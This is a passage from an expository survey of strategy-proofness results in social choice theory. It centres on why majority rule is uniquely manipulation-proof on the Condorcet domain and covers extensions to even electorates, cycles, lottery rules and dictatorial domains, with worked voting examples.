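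The original proof contained an error. In *Correction to "A Strategy-proofness Characterization of Majority Rule"*, Campbell and Kelly (2016) fixed the proof and confirmed that the theorem was correct. Brandt and colleagues separately derived the result in 2023 from a more general theorem, which also covers rules that use lotteries.

### Why the larger domain leaves fewer rules

When the number of voters is odd, every single-peaked profile has a majority winner, so the Condorcet domain contains the single-peaked domain of every line. Each of Moulin's generalised medians is strategy-proof on the single-peaked domain of its own line. But on the Condorcet domain, voters may also have rankings that do not fit that line, which gives them new opportunities to lie.

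Campbell and Kelly illustrate this with the rule that picks the leftmost of the voters' favourites on the line x–y–z. Two voters rank y first and the third ranks z x y, so y wins. If the third voter reports x y z instead, x wins, which this voter prefers to y. Both profiles belong to the Condorcet domain because two of the three voters rank y first. But z x y is not single-peaked on x–y–z, since it places the middle alternative last. No voter can have this ranking on the single-peaked domain, so this manipulation cannot occur there.

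The rightmost favourite fails in the mirror image of this example, and the median favourite fails too:

| Rule on the line x–y–z | True rankings | Honest result | False report | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost favourite | Two with y first, one z x y | y | The third voter reports x y z | x |
| Rightmost favourite | Two with y first, one x z y | y | The third voter reports z y x | z |
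| Median favourite | x z y, z x y, y x z | y | The first voter reports z x y | z |

The median favourite and the majority winner are the same when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, but they can differ when preferences do not fit the line. At the true rankings in the last row, two of the three voters rank y last, and x is the majority winner. An organiser who is unsure whether voters agree on the line should therefore collect full rankings and compare the alternatives head to head. Asking only for favourites and taking their median would give the same result if the line fits, but would lose strategy-proofness if it doesn't.

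Sometimes the ballots fit a different line from the one the organiser chose. For example, if the two supporters of y in the first row both rank y x z, all three voters are single-peaked on y–x–z. Of the 204 profiles for three voters and three alternatives that have a majority winner, 168 are single-peaked on at least one of the three possible lines, but only 64 are single-peaked on any particular one. Majority rule does not depend on a line, so an organiser who uses it does not have to guess which one the voters have in mind.

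Campbell and Kelly conclude that Moulin's results, and their extension to several dimensions by Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, are not robust to large expansions of the domain, even if every profile still has a majority winner. An organiser who can assume that preferences are single-peaked along a line can choose among many strategy-proof rules, including some that favour low budgets or protect a status quo. An organiser who can assume only that a majority winner exists must choose between majority rule and dictatorship.

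### Voters without a favourite

Dictatorship remains strategy-proof under Theorem 1 because every voter's ranking has a top alternative. Campbell and Kelly's Theorem 2 drops this assumption by allowing a voter to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, as some people have done in laboratory experiments. The domain includes every profile that has a majority winner, whether or not any voter's preferences are cyclic. With an odd number of voters and at least three alternatives, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule with full range, dictatorial or not.

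Dictatorship fails because its definition does not fix the outcome when the dictator has no favourite, and every possible choice of outcome gives the dictator a reason to lie. Suppose the dictator has the cycle above and prefers a, b and c to everything else, while all the other voters rank b first. Whatever the rule picks, the dictator prefers some other alternative. If it picks b, for example, the dictator prefers a and can get it by reporting an ordinary ranking with a on top. The false profile still has b as its majority winner, so it is in the domain.

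Majority rule does not have this problem. The proof that no group can manipulate it uses only comparisons between two alternatives at a time and does not require anyone's preferences to form a ranking.

Theorem 1 already shows that a strategy-proof rule with full range must agree with majority rule whenever all voters have ordinary rankings, now that dictatorship is excluded. Campbell and Kelly extend this to cyclic preferences by adding one such voter at a time. Suppose that x is the majority winner but the rule picks y after a voter with cyclic preferences joins. There are two possibilities:

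- If this voter prefers x to y, they can report a ranking with x on top. The profile then has one cyclic voter fewer, so the earlier stage of the proof guarantees that x wins, and the voter gains.
- If this voter prefers y to x, compare them with a voter whose true ranking has y first and x second. With that ranking in the profile, x is still the majority winner and wins by the earlier stage. The voter with this ranking could then get y by reporting the cyclic preferences.

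Either way, someone can manipulate, so the rule must pick x.

Some domains also allow only dictatorship by one particular person. In Theorem 3, Campbell and Kelly drop the requirement of a majority winner. One voter must always have a favourite, while the others may have any preferences, including cyclic ones. The only strategy-proof rule with full range is then dictatorship by that one voter. Any other dictator could have cyclic preferences and would then gain by lying.

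With infinitely many alternatives, even ordinary rankings can lack a favourite. Suppose the alternatives are the whole numbers, and one voter always prefers a larger number. If this voter were a dictator and the rule picked 5, they could get 6 by reporting a ranking with 6 on top. The profile stays in the Condorcet domain if all the other voters share a favourite. Dictatorship is therefore manipulable when there are infinitely many alternatives, so Theorem 1 no longer needs to assume that there is no dictator.

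An organiser could exclude such voters by requiring everyone to have a first choice, a second choice and so on down to some fixed place. Familiar rules could then work with infinitely many options. For example, the organiser could apply the Borda count to the options in at least one voter's top ten. Dictatorship becomes strategy-proof again under this requirement, but Campbell and Kelly note that their proof still rules out every other rule except majority rule.

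### Which reports are admissible

Campbell and Kelly caution that the Condorcet domain is not a product set, so a voter cannot know whether their report is admissible without knowing what the others will report. The theorem covers only profiles that have a majority winner, but a voter in an ordinary election can submit a ranking that leaves no majority winner.

They reply that single-peaked preferences have a related drawback. To know whether a ranking is admissible, a voter must know which line the organiser and the other voters are using. If nobody has fixed the line in advance, the voter again needs to know the other ballots. The same is true of value restriction when it applies to the profile as a whole.

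This reply is convincing for elections between candidates, where voters may disagree about who stands to the left of whom. It is weaker for budgets and tax rates, where the options are already ordered by size. An organiser using a generalised median there only needs to ask each voter for a favourite amount, and any amount on the scale is allowed, whatever the others report. Majority rule on the Condorcet domain has no comparable ballot, because whether a voter's ranking is allowed depends on the other voters' rankings.

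How much the problem matters depends on how close the contests are. With an odd number of voters and strict rankings, every majority margin is odd, and one voter can change it by at most two. A majority winner who beats every rival by three votes or more therefore remains the majority winner whatever any single voter reports, so every such report is admissible and none can change the result. A single voter can move the profile outside the domain only if the majority winner beats some rival by exactly one vote. A group of k voters who coordinate can change a margin by up to 2k, so the winner must lead every rival by more than 2k votes to be certain of remaining the majority winner whatever they report.

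Another approach is to let voters report preferences from outside the domain, and to choose the winner in those cases so that false reports don't help them. Dasgupta and Maskin show in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* that on any domain without majority cycles, such as the single-peaked preferences on a fixed line, one can extend majority rule so that groups cannot gain even by reporting preferences from outside the domain.

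Suppose three voters truly rank a b c, b c a and c b a, so b is the majority winner. The third voter can create a cycle by reporting c a b, which is not single-peaked on a–b–c. If the organiser's extension picks b at the resulting profile, the third voter gains nothing. Campbell and Kelly report that no such extension works for the whole Condorcet domain. Whatever the organiser's extension picks at profiles without a majority winner, there is some profile with a majority winner where a voter can gain by a false report that creates a profile without one.

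## Even electorates, ties and equal treatment

The theorem that singles out majority rule on the Condorcet domain assumes an odd number of voters. With an even number, majority rule is still strategy-proof there, but so are many other rules, including some that never elect the majority winner. Majority rule is again the only one left if the rule must also resist small groups of voters who misreport their preferences together, or must treat all voters equally and all alternatives equally.

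### Why one voter cannot replace the majority winner

When the number of voters is even, every majority margin is even. A majority winner therefore leads each rival by at least two votes, as in a vote of three to one. One changed ballot can shift a margin by at most two, which can produce a tie but cannot put a rival ahead. As Brandt and colleagues point out, the Condorcet domain then splits into separate parts, one for each possible majority winner, and no voter can move the election from one part to another by misreporting alone.

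Strategy-proofness compares only profiles that differ in one ballot. If no single ballot can change the majority winner from a to b, an organiser can therefore use one strategy-proof rule where a is the majority winner and an unrelated one where b is, and the combination is still strategy-proof. With an odd number of voters, a single ballot can turn a lead of one vote into a deficit of one. Such changes connect the profiles where a wins to those where b wins, and the uniqueness proof depends on them.

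Ties also shrink the domain in small committees. With three alternatives, adding a fourth voter reduces the share of profiles that have a majority winner from 94% to 44% (576 of 1,296).

### Rules that ignore the majority

In the simplest case, with two voters, an alternative needs both votes to beat another, so a profile has a majority winner only if the voters share a favourite. Campbell and Kelly give the example of a rule that always picks voter 1's second choice. Suppose both voters rank a first and voter 1's ranking is a b c, so b wins. Voter 1 would rather have a, but could get it only by reporting a ranking such as b a c, which would give the two ballots different favourites and put the profile outside the domain. Voter 1's only false report within the domain is a c b, which elects c, their last choice. Voter 2's report has no effect. The rule is strategy-proof, has full range and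 has no dictator, yet it never elects the alternative that both voters like best.

In 2003 Campbell and Kelly knew of no such rule for four or more voters, but the same idea works in that case. One rule picks voter 1's favourite among all the alternatives except the majority winner. Voter 1 cannot change which alternative the rule excludes, so they do best by ranking the others honestly. Another rule elects b when a is the majority winner, c when b is, and a when c is. No single voter can change its result, and b wins even if everyone ranks a first.

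In *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Rules over the Condorcet Domain* (2007), Merrill described the strategy-proof rules for even electorates and called the situation "quite different" from the odd case. Her undergraduate thesis, *Strategy-Proofness on the Condorcet Domain*, fully characterises the rules for strict rankings and gives some results for voters who may be indifferent between alternatives. In 2011 she published a counterpart of the odd-number theorem for even electorates.

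Requiring efficiency would exclude the rules above, but many others would remain. Brandt and colleagues proved that, on the profiles that share a given majority winner, any efficient strategy-proof rule, even one that uses lotteries, is a weighted combination of majority rule and dictatorships. It follows that, with at least four voters and no lotteries, the rule must be either majority rule or dictatorship by one voter on each such set of profiles. Two voters cannot both have the power to impose their favourites, because if one ranked b first, the other ranked c first and everyone else ranked a first, b and c would both have to win.

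The dictator may differ from one part to another. With four voters and three alternatives, each of the three parts can use majority rule or any of four dictators, so 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 rules are efficient and strategy-proof. They consist of majority rule, four dictatorships and 120 hybrids. In one hybrid, voter 1's top choice wins when a is the majority winner, and otherwise the majority winner is elected. If voter 1 ranks b c a and the other three rank a c b, then b wins, although three of the four voters rank it last.

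Lotteries allow stranger rules, because the weight on majority rule can be negative. Brandt and colleagues give an example with three alternatives and n voters. Each ballot adds 1/(n − 1) to its favourite's chance of winning, and the rule then subtracts the same amount from the majority winner's chance. Suppose two of four voters rank a first, one ranks the alternatives b, a, c and one ranks them c, a, b. The majority winner is a, and subtracting 1/3 from its chance leaves each alternative with a 1/3 chance of winning. Brandt and colleagues conclude that it seems impossible to concisely describe all strategy-proof lottery rules on this domain when the number of voters is even.

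### Conditions that restore uniqueness

Two voters acting together can change a margin by four, enough to turn a lead of two into a deficit of two. In the hybrid above, two of the three voters who rank a c b can report c a b instead. This makes c the majority winner, so c wins, and both voters prefer it to b. Campbell and Kelly state, without printing the proof, that for an even number of voters, majority rule is the only non-dictatorial rule on the Condorcet domain that neither individuals nor pairs can manipulate. Brandt and colleagues proved a similar result for groups of any size. With at least three alternatives and at least three voters, odd or even in number, the only group-strategy-proof rules with full range are majority rule and dictatorships, even when lotteries are allowed.

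Requiring equal treatment of voters (anonymity) and of alternatives (neutrality) also restores uniqueness. Campbell and Kelly proved in 2015 that with at least four alternatives and at least three voters, majority rule is the only strategy-proof, anonymous and neutral rule on the Condorcet domain. In their 2016 correction note, they stress that this holds whether the number of voters is odd or even. The theorem needs both anonymity and neutrality. The rule that chooses voter 1's favorite among all alternatives except the majority winner is neutral but not anonymous. The rule that chooses the majority winner, but replaces a with b, b with c and c with a, is anonymous but not neutral.

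If there are at least four voters and the organiser already requires efficiency, only one equal-treatment condition is needed, either anonymity or neutrality. Anonymity excludes any rule with a dictator on some part of the domain. Neutrality requires the same rule on every part, which leaves only majority rule and ordinary dictatorships.

The following example, with six voters and three alternatives, uses anonymity and neutrality together without efficiency. Suppose two voters rank a b c, two rank a c b, and the other two may report anything. Four of the six voters rank a first, so a is always the majority winner.

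- If the remaining two voters also split between a b c and a c b, swapping b and c on every ballot gives the same six ballots in a different order. The rule cannot favour b over c or c over b, so it must pick a.
- If some other pair of reports made b win, the mirror-image reports would make c win. All three alternatives could then win, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, one of the two voters would be a dictator as long as the other four ballots stayed the same. Anonymity excludes that.

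So a wins whatever the remaining two voters report. It still wins if the other four reorder b and c, since they still rank it first. Any alternative that four of the six voters rank first must therefore win, and the last step of the odd-number proof extends this to every majority winner.

This argument requires a bare majority that can split equally between two rankings. With four, eight or twelve voters, a bare majority is three, five or seven, and an odd number of voters cannot split equally. Campbell and Kelly left open the case of three alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four. In *Another strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, Powers and Wells (2023) proved that majority rule is the only strategy-proof, anonymous and neutral rule in that case too. In *Strategy-proof social choice functions on Condorcet domains*, Wells (2024) identified further domains where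 only majority rule meets these three conditions, and studied the rules that become possible without anonymity.

### A similar theorem for plurality voting

Plurality rule, like majority rule, has a uniqueness theorem of this kind. Campbell and Kelly (2016), in *A Strategy‐Proofness Characterization of Plurality Rule*, consider all profiles in which one alternative has more first places than any other. With at least four voters and at least four alternatives, plurality rule is the only strategy-proof rule on that domain with full range and no dictator. The number of voters may be odd or even.

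Suppose a has the most first-place votes, but a voter prefers b. This voter does not rank a first, so no false report can reduce a's total. Since b is at least one vote behind, the voter's support can at most tie b with a. The tied profile is outside the domain, so the false report does not count as a manipulation.

Two voters acting together may be able to manipulate plurality voting where one voter cannot. If three of seven voters rank a first, two rank b first and two rank c first, a wins. If both supporters of c prefer b to a, they can report b as their favourite and elect b by four votes to three. Plurality voting is therefore not group-strategy-proof on its own domain, whereas majority rule is group-strategy-proof on the Condorcet domain.

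The plurality domain includes some profiles with majority cycles. If three voters rank a b c, two rank b c a and two rank c a b, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, but a has the most first places. In a large electorate, exact ties for the most first places are rare, so nearly every election belongs to this domain. Each theorem singles out a rule on a domain that suits that rule, so uniqueness alone is a weak reason to prefer majority rule to plurality. Campbell and Kelly had a practical motive. An organiser often needs a rule that works for every profile, but no such rule can be strategy-proof everywhere without a dictator, so the organiser may ask for strategy-proofness only on a significant part of the profiles.

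### Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem

Dasgupta and Maskin compare rules across many domains instead of fixing one. Each of their domains is a product set, in which every voter may independently hold any preference from the same permitted list. The Condorcet domain is not a product set, so their theorem complements Campbell and Kelly's but does not include it as a special case.

They avoid ties by assuming a continuum of voters, one for every number between 0 and 1, so that only shares of the electorate matter. An exact 50-50 split then has probability zero. They also let the list of candidates vary, so a rule must name a winner for each set of candidates who might run. The table gives their six conditions and, for each one, a rule that meets the other five.

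| Condition | What it requires | A rule that meets only the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Group-strategy-proofness | No group can misreport so that all its members gain | With two candidates, elect the less popular one unless everyone agrees |
| Pareto principle | If everyone prefers x to y and x is running, y does not win | If every permitted ranking puts x above y, elect y |
| Anonymity | The result stays the same if voters exchange preferences | Dictatorship |
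| Neutrality | If candidates swap places on every ballot, the result changes accordingly | On a line, elect the favourite of the voter 40% of the way from the left |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The winner still wins if losing candidates withdraw | The Borda count, if only a b c, b c a and c a b are permitted |
| Decisiveness | Ties arise only at exceptional vote shares | With two candidates, elect the favourite of a randomly drawn voter |

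Theorem 4 states that any rule that meets all six conditions on some domain is majority rule on that domain. Theorem 2 states that majority rule meets them exactly when the list of permitted rankings satisfies Sen's value restriction, which holds for exactly the lists that rule out majority cycles. Together, the theorems imply that no rule meets all six conditions on a list that allows majority cycles. Dasgupta and Maskin had shown in 2008 that majority rule satisfies similar conditions, not including strategy-proofness, on more domains than any other rule, but other rules could still satisfy those conditions on some domains.

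The proof begins with two candidates, x and y. Suppose 60% of voters prefer x but y wins. By anonymity and neutrality, x must then win when 60% prefer y. In this second profile, a third of y's supporters, or 20% of the electorate, can pretend to prefer x. This recreates the first profile, so y wins, which is the outcome the liars prefer. A group-strategy-proof rule must therefore elect whichever candidate the majority prefers.

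With more candidates, suppose y wins although a majority prefers x to y. If all the other candidates withdraw, independence requires y to keep winning, which contradicts the result for two candidates. The winner must therefore be a candidate whom no other beats. This argument works on any domain because it considers only two candidates at a time. If the permitted rankings include both orders of x and y, the argument can use the reversed profile. If they include only one order, all voters prefer the same candidate of the two, and the Pareto principle selects that candidate.

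Dasgupta and Maskin prove separately that a group-strategy-proof and decisive voting rule must also choose the winner from voters' rankings alone. This excludes range voting, where voters grade each candidate and the highest total wins. A voter who honestly grades two candidates 8 and 7 out of 10 does better by reporting 10 and 1.

### How much independence contributes

Dasgupta and Maskin describe independence of irrelevant alternatives as arguably the least obvious of their conditions. They defend it as a protection against vote splitting, and give a stylised version of the 2016 Republican primaries:

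| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 35% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 25% | Kasich | Rubio | Trump |

Plurality voting elects Trump, although Rubio and Kasich would each beat him by 60% to 40% in a two-person race. A run-off elects Rubio, but Kasich would beat Rubio by 65% to 35% if Trump withdrew. Majority rule elects Kasich because he beats each of the others head to head.

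The Borda count is one of the rules that independence excludes. When only the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b are permitted, an honest ballot gives each candidate the largest possible points advantage over any candidate the voter likes less. For example, a voter who ranks the candidates b c a gives b one point more than c. Reporting a b c would also give b one point more than c, and reporting c a b would give b two points fewer. Voters therefore cannot gain by reporting a different permitted ranking, alone or in a group.

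If 35% of voters hold a b c, 33% hold b c a and 32% hold c a b, the Borda scores per hundred voters are 102 for a, 101 for b and 97 for c, so a wins. But 65% of voters prefer c to a, so c would win if b withdrew. Majority rule elects nobody here. In an earlier draft, Dasgupta and Maskin claimed that with three candidates and a sufficiently rich domain, only majority rule and the Borda count satisfy the conditions other than independence. The published version omits this claim. Independence matters less to an organiser whose list of options is fixed and who does not mind if losing options affect the result, so the theorem gives that organiser less reason to choose majority rule.

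### Small groups and finite electorates

Large groups may find it hard to coordinate their lies, so Dasgupta and Maskin also prove their theorem for groups limited to any size, however small. Suppose only groups smaller than 1% of the electorate can coordinate. If a candidate with 50.4% support lost, the earlier argument would need only 0.8% of voters to lie, so that candidate must win. If the same candidate lost with 51.2% support, 0.8% of voters could gain by pretending to support the rival, which would bring the share back to 50.4%, where the candidate wins. Repeating this step covers every majority.

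Dasgupta and Maskin remark that with finitely many voters, the same reasoning should need only ordinary strategy-proofness. It also works for an even electorate if ties stay in the domain. Suppose three of four voters prefer y to x, but x wins. One supporter of y can create a tie by claiming to prefer x. A rule that treats voters and candidates equally must then give x and y equal chances, so the lie turns y's certain defeat into an even chance of winning. The Condorcet domain excludes the tied profile, so this manipulation does not count there.

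A continuum of voters is a poor model of a small committee, where ties are common. If four voters each choose between two candidates at random, they tie in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5%. With 1,000 voters, they tie about 2.5% of the time. Merrill's thesis similarly notes that the continuum only approximates large electorates and gives no exact answer for a given even number of voters.

### False reports from outside the domain

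The results so far assume that voters who lie about their preferences still report ones that the domain permits. Dasgupta and Maskin think this is reasonable for some public goods. If citizens choose the level of a service funded by an equal tax, and both the service and their remaining income have diminishing returns for them, their preferences are single-peaked. If they can state only their favourite level on the ballot, every report stays within the domain. In a presidential election, however, voters can submit any ranking, including one outside the domain.

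Dasgupta and Maskin extended majority rule to handle such elections. If there is no single majority winner, the extended rule usually picks a winner at random from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of candidates who each beat every candidate outside the group. In a majority cycle among a, b and c, the Smith set contains all three. They state in Theorem 3 that if voters' true preferences come from a list that rules out cycles, the extended rule meets all six conditions, even when groups of voters may report any rankings.

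Suppose x is the true majority winner, but a group of voters misreports its preferences and no candidate is then a majority winner. Some candidate z in the new Smith set must at least tie with x on the reported ballots. Since x beats z under the true preferences, at least one member of the group who prefers x to z must have ranked z above x. z may now win, which that member would find worse than x winning.

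This proves the theorem because Dasgupta and Maskin count a lie as profitable only if it gives no member of the group any chance of a worse result. But a voter willing to gamble may still want to lie. Take the earlier example in which the true rankings are a b c, b c a and c b a, and the third voter creates a cycle by reporting c a b. Under the extended rule, each candidate then wins with probability one third. If this voter values c at 10, b at 1 and a at 0, lying replaces a certain value of 1 with an average of about 3.7. Brandt and colleagues use a stricter definition for lotteries, which requires honesty to be at least as good for every set of values consistent with a voter's ranking. By that definition, the extended rule is manipulable here.

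## When some profiles have no majority winner

Majority rule is strategy-proof as long as every profile, true or reported, has a majority winner. Nearly all public elections have one, but an organiser who lets voters submit any ranking needs a plan for profiles that don't. Whichever single alternative the plan picks, some voter can gain by lying. Lotteries and rules that return several winners can do better, but they may elect unpopular alternatives, protect only some voters, or leave the final choice open.

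### Why no choice at a cycle is safe

Suppose that a rule elects the majority winner whenever there is one, and that three voters report a b c, b c a and c a b. These ballots form a majority cycle, so the rule must choose between a, b and c in some other way. Whatever it chooses, one of the voters may have gained by lying:

| Choice at the cycle | Voter who gains | True ranking | Reported ranking | Winner if honest |
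|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | Third | c b a | c a b | b |
| a | First | a c b | a b c | c |
| b | Second | b a c | b c a | a |

The first row is the earlier example of a voter who creates a cycle by reporting c a b instead of c b a. With honest reports, b beats both a and c by two votes to one, but after the lie the rule picks c, this voter's favourite. The other two rows work the same way.

The argument extends to any larger odd number of voters, because adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings leaves every majority margin unchanged. It also extends to more alternatives. Suppose a fourth alternative, d, comes last on all three ballots in the cycle, and the rule picks d there. If the first voter truly ranks d c a b, an honest ballot makes c the majority winner, while reporting a b c d produces the cycle and elects d.

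The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any such rule can be manipulated at some profile, since the rule has full range and no dictator. Campbell and Kelly (2002) proved that, for extensions of majority rule, at least one such profile has a majority winner. So even an organiser who knows that the true preferences have a majority winner cannot count on honest reports.

Knowing which line the voters' preferences follow would help. The true rankings in each row of the table are single-peaked, but the middle alternative is b in the first row, c in the second and a in the third. If the organiser knew that the line was a–b–c, they could pick b at the cycle, and no voter with preferences on that line would have a reason to create the cycle. Dasgupta and Maskin's extension of majority rule similarly relies on a list of true rankings that rules out cycles. The Condorcet domain allows all three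 lines, and no single choice at the cycle is safe for all of them.

With three voters and three alternatives, 12 of the 216 profiles are cycles. For each cycle, whatever the rule picks there, exactly one profile with a majority winner lets a voter gain by creating the cycle. One voter can also gain at the cycle itself by ending it. For example, if the rule picks c, the voter with a b c gets their last choice and can elect b by reporting b a c. Voters can therefore manipulate at 24 of the 216 profiles, however the organiser chooses at cycles. Plurality voting with an alphabetical tie-break is manipulable at 36.

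### What lotteries allow

As before, a lottery rule is strategy-proof if a voter who reports their true ranking gets at least as high an expected value as they would from any other report, for all values that fit their true ranking. Full range now means that each alternative wins for certain at some profile.

Gibbard's 1977 theorem on lotteries shows that, when there are at least three alternatives and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rules with full range are *random dictatorships*. Such a rule draws one voter with fixed probabilities and elects that voter's favourite. Voters can't gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if its voter is drawn, and then the alternative ranked first on it wins.

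Lederer (2025) notes in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that the version with equal chances is the only strategy-proof rule that treats voters equally and always elects an alternative that everyone ranks first. Its weakness is that it never elects a compromise that no voter ranks first. If 50 voters rank a c b and 50 rank b c a, c cannot win, although electing a or b gives half of the voters their last choice. The rule can also elect an alternative that almost everyone ranks last. If 99 of 100 voters rank b last and one ranks it first, b still has a 1% chance of winning.

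Lotteries add little to majority rule on the Condorcet domain. Brandt and colleagues proved that with an odd number of voters and at least three alternatives, a lottery rule with full range is strategy-proof exactly when it is a mixture of majority rule and a random dictatorship. The organiser in effect draws lots to decide whether to use majority rule or let a particular voter choose the winner. Suppose majority rule has a 70% chance of being used and each of three voters has a 10% chance of dictating. If the ballots are a b c, b a c and c b a, then b has an 80% chance of winning, and a and c have 10% each. Majority rule is the only one of these mixtures that gives no voter a fixed chance of dictating.

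The proof uses the fact that, under a strategy-proof lottery rule, a voter who swaps two adjacent alternatives on their ballot cannot change any other alternative's chance of winning. Suppose a voter ranks c last and may report either a b c or b a c. If one of these ballots gave c a lower chance, a voter who thought c much worse than both a and b would submit it, whichever of a and b they preferred.

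Like Campbell and Kelly, Brandt and colleagues start their proof by fixing the ballots of a bare majority that ranks alternative *a* first. Gibbard's theorem then applies to the other voters, so each of them has some fixed chance of dictating the outcome, and *a* wins otherwise.

We must still show that these chances are the same when another alternative is the majority winner. Suppose one voter ranks c a b, and all the others switch from a b c to b a c, one after another. The majority winner changes from a to b, but c never moves on any ballot, so its chance of winning stays the same. That chance is the c a b voter's chance of dictating. With an even number of voters, this argument fails because the sequence passes through a profile where a and b tie, which the Condorcet domain excludes.

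### Adding cycles to the domain

The same fact shows what happens if the organiser adds the cycle a b c, b c a, c a b to the domain. Suppose majority rule has weight w in the mixture and the three voters have weights g₁, g₂ and g₃, with all four weights adding up to 1.

- If the first voter swaps a and b, b becomes the majority winner. Since c has not moved, its chance at the cycle must equal its chance now, which is g₃.
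- If the second voter instead swaps b and c, c becomes the majority winner and a has not moved, so a's chance at the cycle is g₁.
- If the third voter instead swaps c and a, a becomes the majority winner and b has not moved, so b's chance at the cycle is g₂.

The three probabilities at the cycle must add up to 1, so w is zero. Adding a single profile therefore leaves majority rule with no weight in the mixture.

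Brandt and colleagues prove this for every *connected* domain that contains the Condorcet domain and at least one further profile, again with an odd number of voters. Only random dictatorships are then strategy-proof with full range. A domain is connected if it meets two conditions:

- Any profile in it can turn into any other through a series of steps, each of which swaps two neighbouring alternatives on one ballot and stays in the domain.
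- If every voter has the same alternatives above x in both profiles, some such series never moves x.

The theorem needs this condition because some profiles differ from every other profile in the domain by more than one voter's ranking. Suppose nine voters split equally between the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by six to three. One voter can only reduce a majority to five to four, so nobody can end the cycle alone. Adding only this profile to the Condorcet domain therefore lets the rule pick any alternative there and remain strategy-proof.

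The organiser could even add every profile at which each alternative loses to some other by at least three votes, and elect one fixed alternative at all of them. A single voter cannot move the outcome between these profiles and those with a majority winner. With a fixed alternative as the fallback, one voter can therefore profit from a cycle only if at least one contest in it has a one-vote margin, which will seldom happen in a large electorate.

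For an even number of voters, Brandt and colleagues break ties by adding one fixed ranking to the ballots. Since every majority margin is even, this extra ballot matters only when two alternatives tie. The domain consists of all profiles that have a majority winner once the extra ballot is included. With four voters and three alternatives, 1,206 of the 1,296 profiles qualify, compared with 576 without the extra ballot.

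With at least four voters, the same two results hold on this domain if tie-broken majority rule replaces ordinary majority rule. The tie-broken rule is strategy-proof because the extra ballot works like a voter who never changes their report, so any manipulation would also be a manipulation of majority rule with an odd number of voters. However, the fixed ranking favours some alternatives. Brandt and colleagues show that extending the domain to every profile where some alternative is unbeaten, with or without ties, leaves only random dictatorships.

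Groups of voters can exploit some cycles that a single voter cannot. In the example with nine voters, suppose the rule picks a at the cycle. The six voters who rank b c a or c a b all prefer c to a, and they can elect c by putting it first. Brandt and colleagues prove that after adding to the domain any profile where every alternative loses to another, only dictatorships are group-strategy-proof with full range. This holds for odd and even electorates, whether or not the domain is connected.

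Random dictatorships are not group-strategy-proof either. If one voter ranks c a b and all the others rank b a c, every voter risks getting their last choice. They can avoid the risk by all reporting a as their favourite, and if they dislike their last choice enough, they all gain.

### Short lists that force dictatorship

Even when each voter is restricted to a short list of permitted rankings, dictatorships may be the only strategy-proof rules that satisfy unanimity. Aswal, Chatterji and Sen studied lists with this property in 2003 under the name *dictatorial domains*.

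One dictatorial domain contains only eight of the 24 rankings of four alternatives. The alternatives a, b, c and d are arranged around a ring, and each voter ranks them in order from any starting point, in either direction, which gives rankings such as b c d a and b a d c. Single-peaked preferences over four alternatives on a line also allow eight rankings, yet all of Moulin's generalised medians are strategy-proof there.

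Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2026), in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*, found a condition that is enough to force dictatorship when each alternative comes first in at least one permitted ranking. It has two parts:

- Any permitted ranking can turn into any other through swaps of neighbouring alternatives, without leaving the list.
- Starting from any permitted ranking, such swaps can lead to at least two different new favourites, where only the last swap changes the favourite.

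All six rankings of a, b and c satisfy both parts. From a b c, one swap gives b a c, which makes b the new favourite. Two swaps give a c b and then c a b, which makes c the new favourite. The single-peaked rankings on a–b–c fail the second part, because b is the only new favourite within reach of a b c.

This allows a rule that is not dictatorial. Let the first voter's favourite win unless it is a, in which case the second voter chooses between a and b. If the first voter ranks a b c and the second chooses b, the first voter cannot do better, since reporting c as the favourite would elect c, which this voter ranks last. If the list also included a c b, a first voter with that ranking would prefer c to b and would gain by reporting c as the favourite.

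The condition is not necessary for dictatorship. The eight rankings on the ring fail the first part of the condition, because no two of them differ by a single swap. Panda and colleagues describe the full characterisation of dictatorial domains as an open problem.

Panda and colleagues mainly study voters who can tell only small lies, swapping two neighbouring alternatives in their ranking, because they have limited information or are limited in what they may report. On the ring, no small lie is available, so these voters cannot manipulate any rule. Panda and colleagues prove that if requiring a rule to resist small lies is enough to force dictatorship, the list must satisfy their condition. The converse holds on lists where every unanimous rule that resists small lies depends only on the voters' favourites. It is unknown whether all lists that satisfy their condition have this property.

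Ruling out large lies does not help an organiser extend majority rule to profiles with cycles, because small lies are enough to manipulate the result. In each of the three manipulations at the start, the voter keeps their favourite first and swaps only the other two alternatives.

### Protecting only some voters

Other approaches change what the rule may return or which false reports count as manipulation. The table shows how four rules respond when the third voter, whose true ranking is c b a, creates a cycle by reporting c a b.

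| Rule | Honest result | Result after the lie | Does the voter gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority winner, otherwise c | b | c | Yes |
| Favourite of a randomly drawn voter | a, b or c, with equal chances | The same | No |
| Majority winner, otherwise an equal lottery | b | a, b or c, with equal chances | Only if b is worth less than halfway from a to c |
| Majority winner, otherwise all three | b | a, b and c together | Depends on the final choice |

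Lederer studies lottery rules that are strategy-proof for voters with certain values but not for all voters. One rule elects any alternative that all but at most k voters rank first, and otherwise elects the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. Suppose k is 2 and, of ten voters, seven rank x first and two rank z first. The last voter ranks y first, x second and z last. If this voter reports honestly, x has a 70% chance of winning, z 20% and y 10%. If the voter instead reports x as the favourite, x is certain to win.

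Suppose this voter values y at 10 and z at 0. If x is worth 4, the voter does better by lying, because the honest lottery is worth only 3.8. If x is worth 3, the lottery is worth 3.1 and honesty is better. In general, voters have no reason to lie under this rule if the gap in value between their favourite and their second choice is at least k times the gap between their second choice and their last.

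Another of Lederer's rules elects the alternative that more than half of the voters rank first, if there is one. Otherwise, it picks at random, with equal chances, among the alternatives that at least one voter ranks first. With three alternatives, voters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences if they value their second choice at no more than halfway between the other two. With more alternatives, the same holds for voters whose gap in value between their first and second choices is at least the sum of the gaps between their second choice and each lower one.

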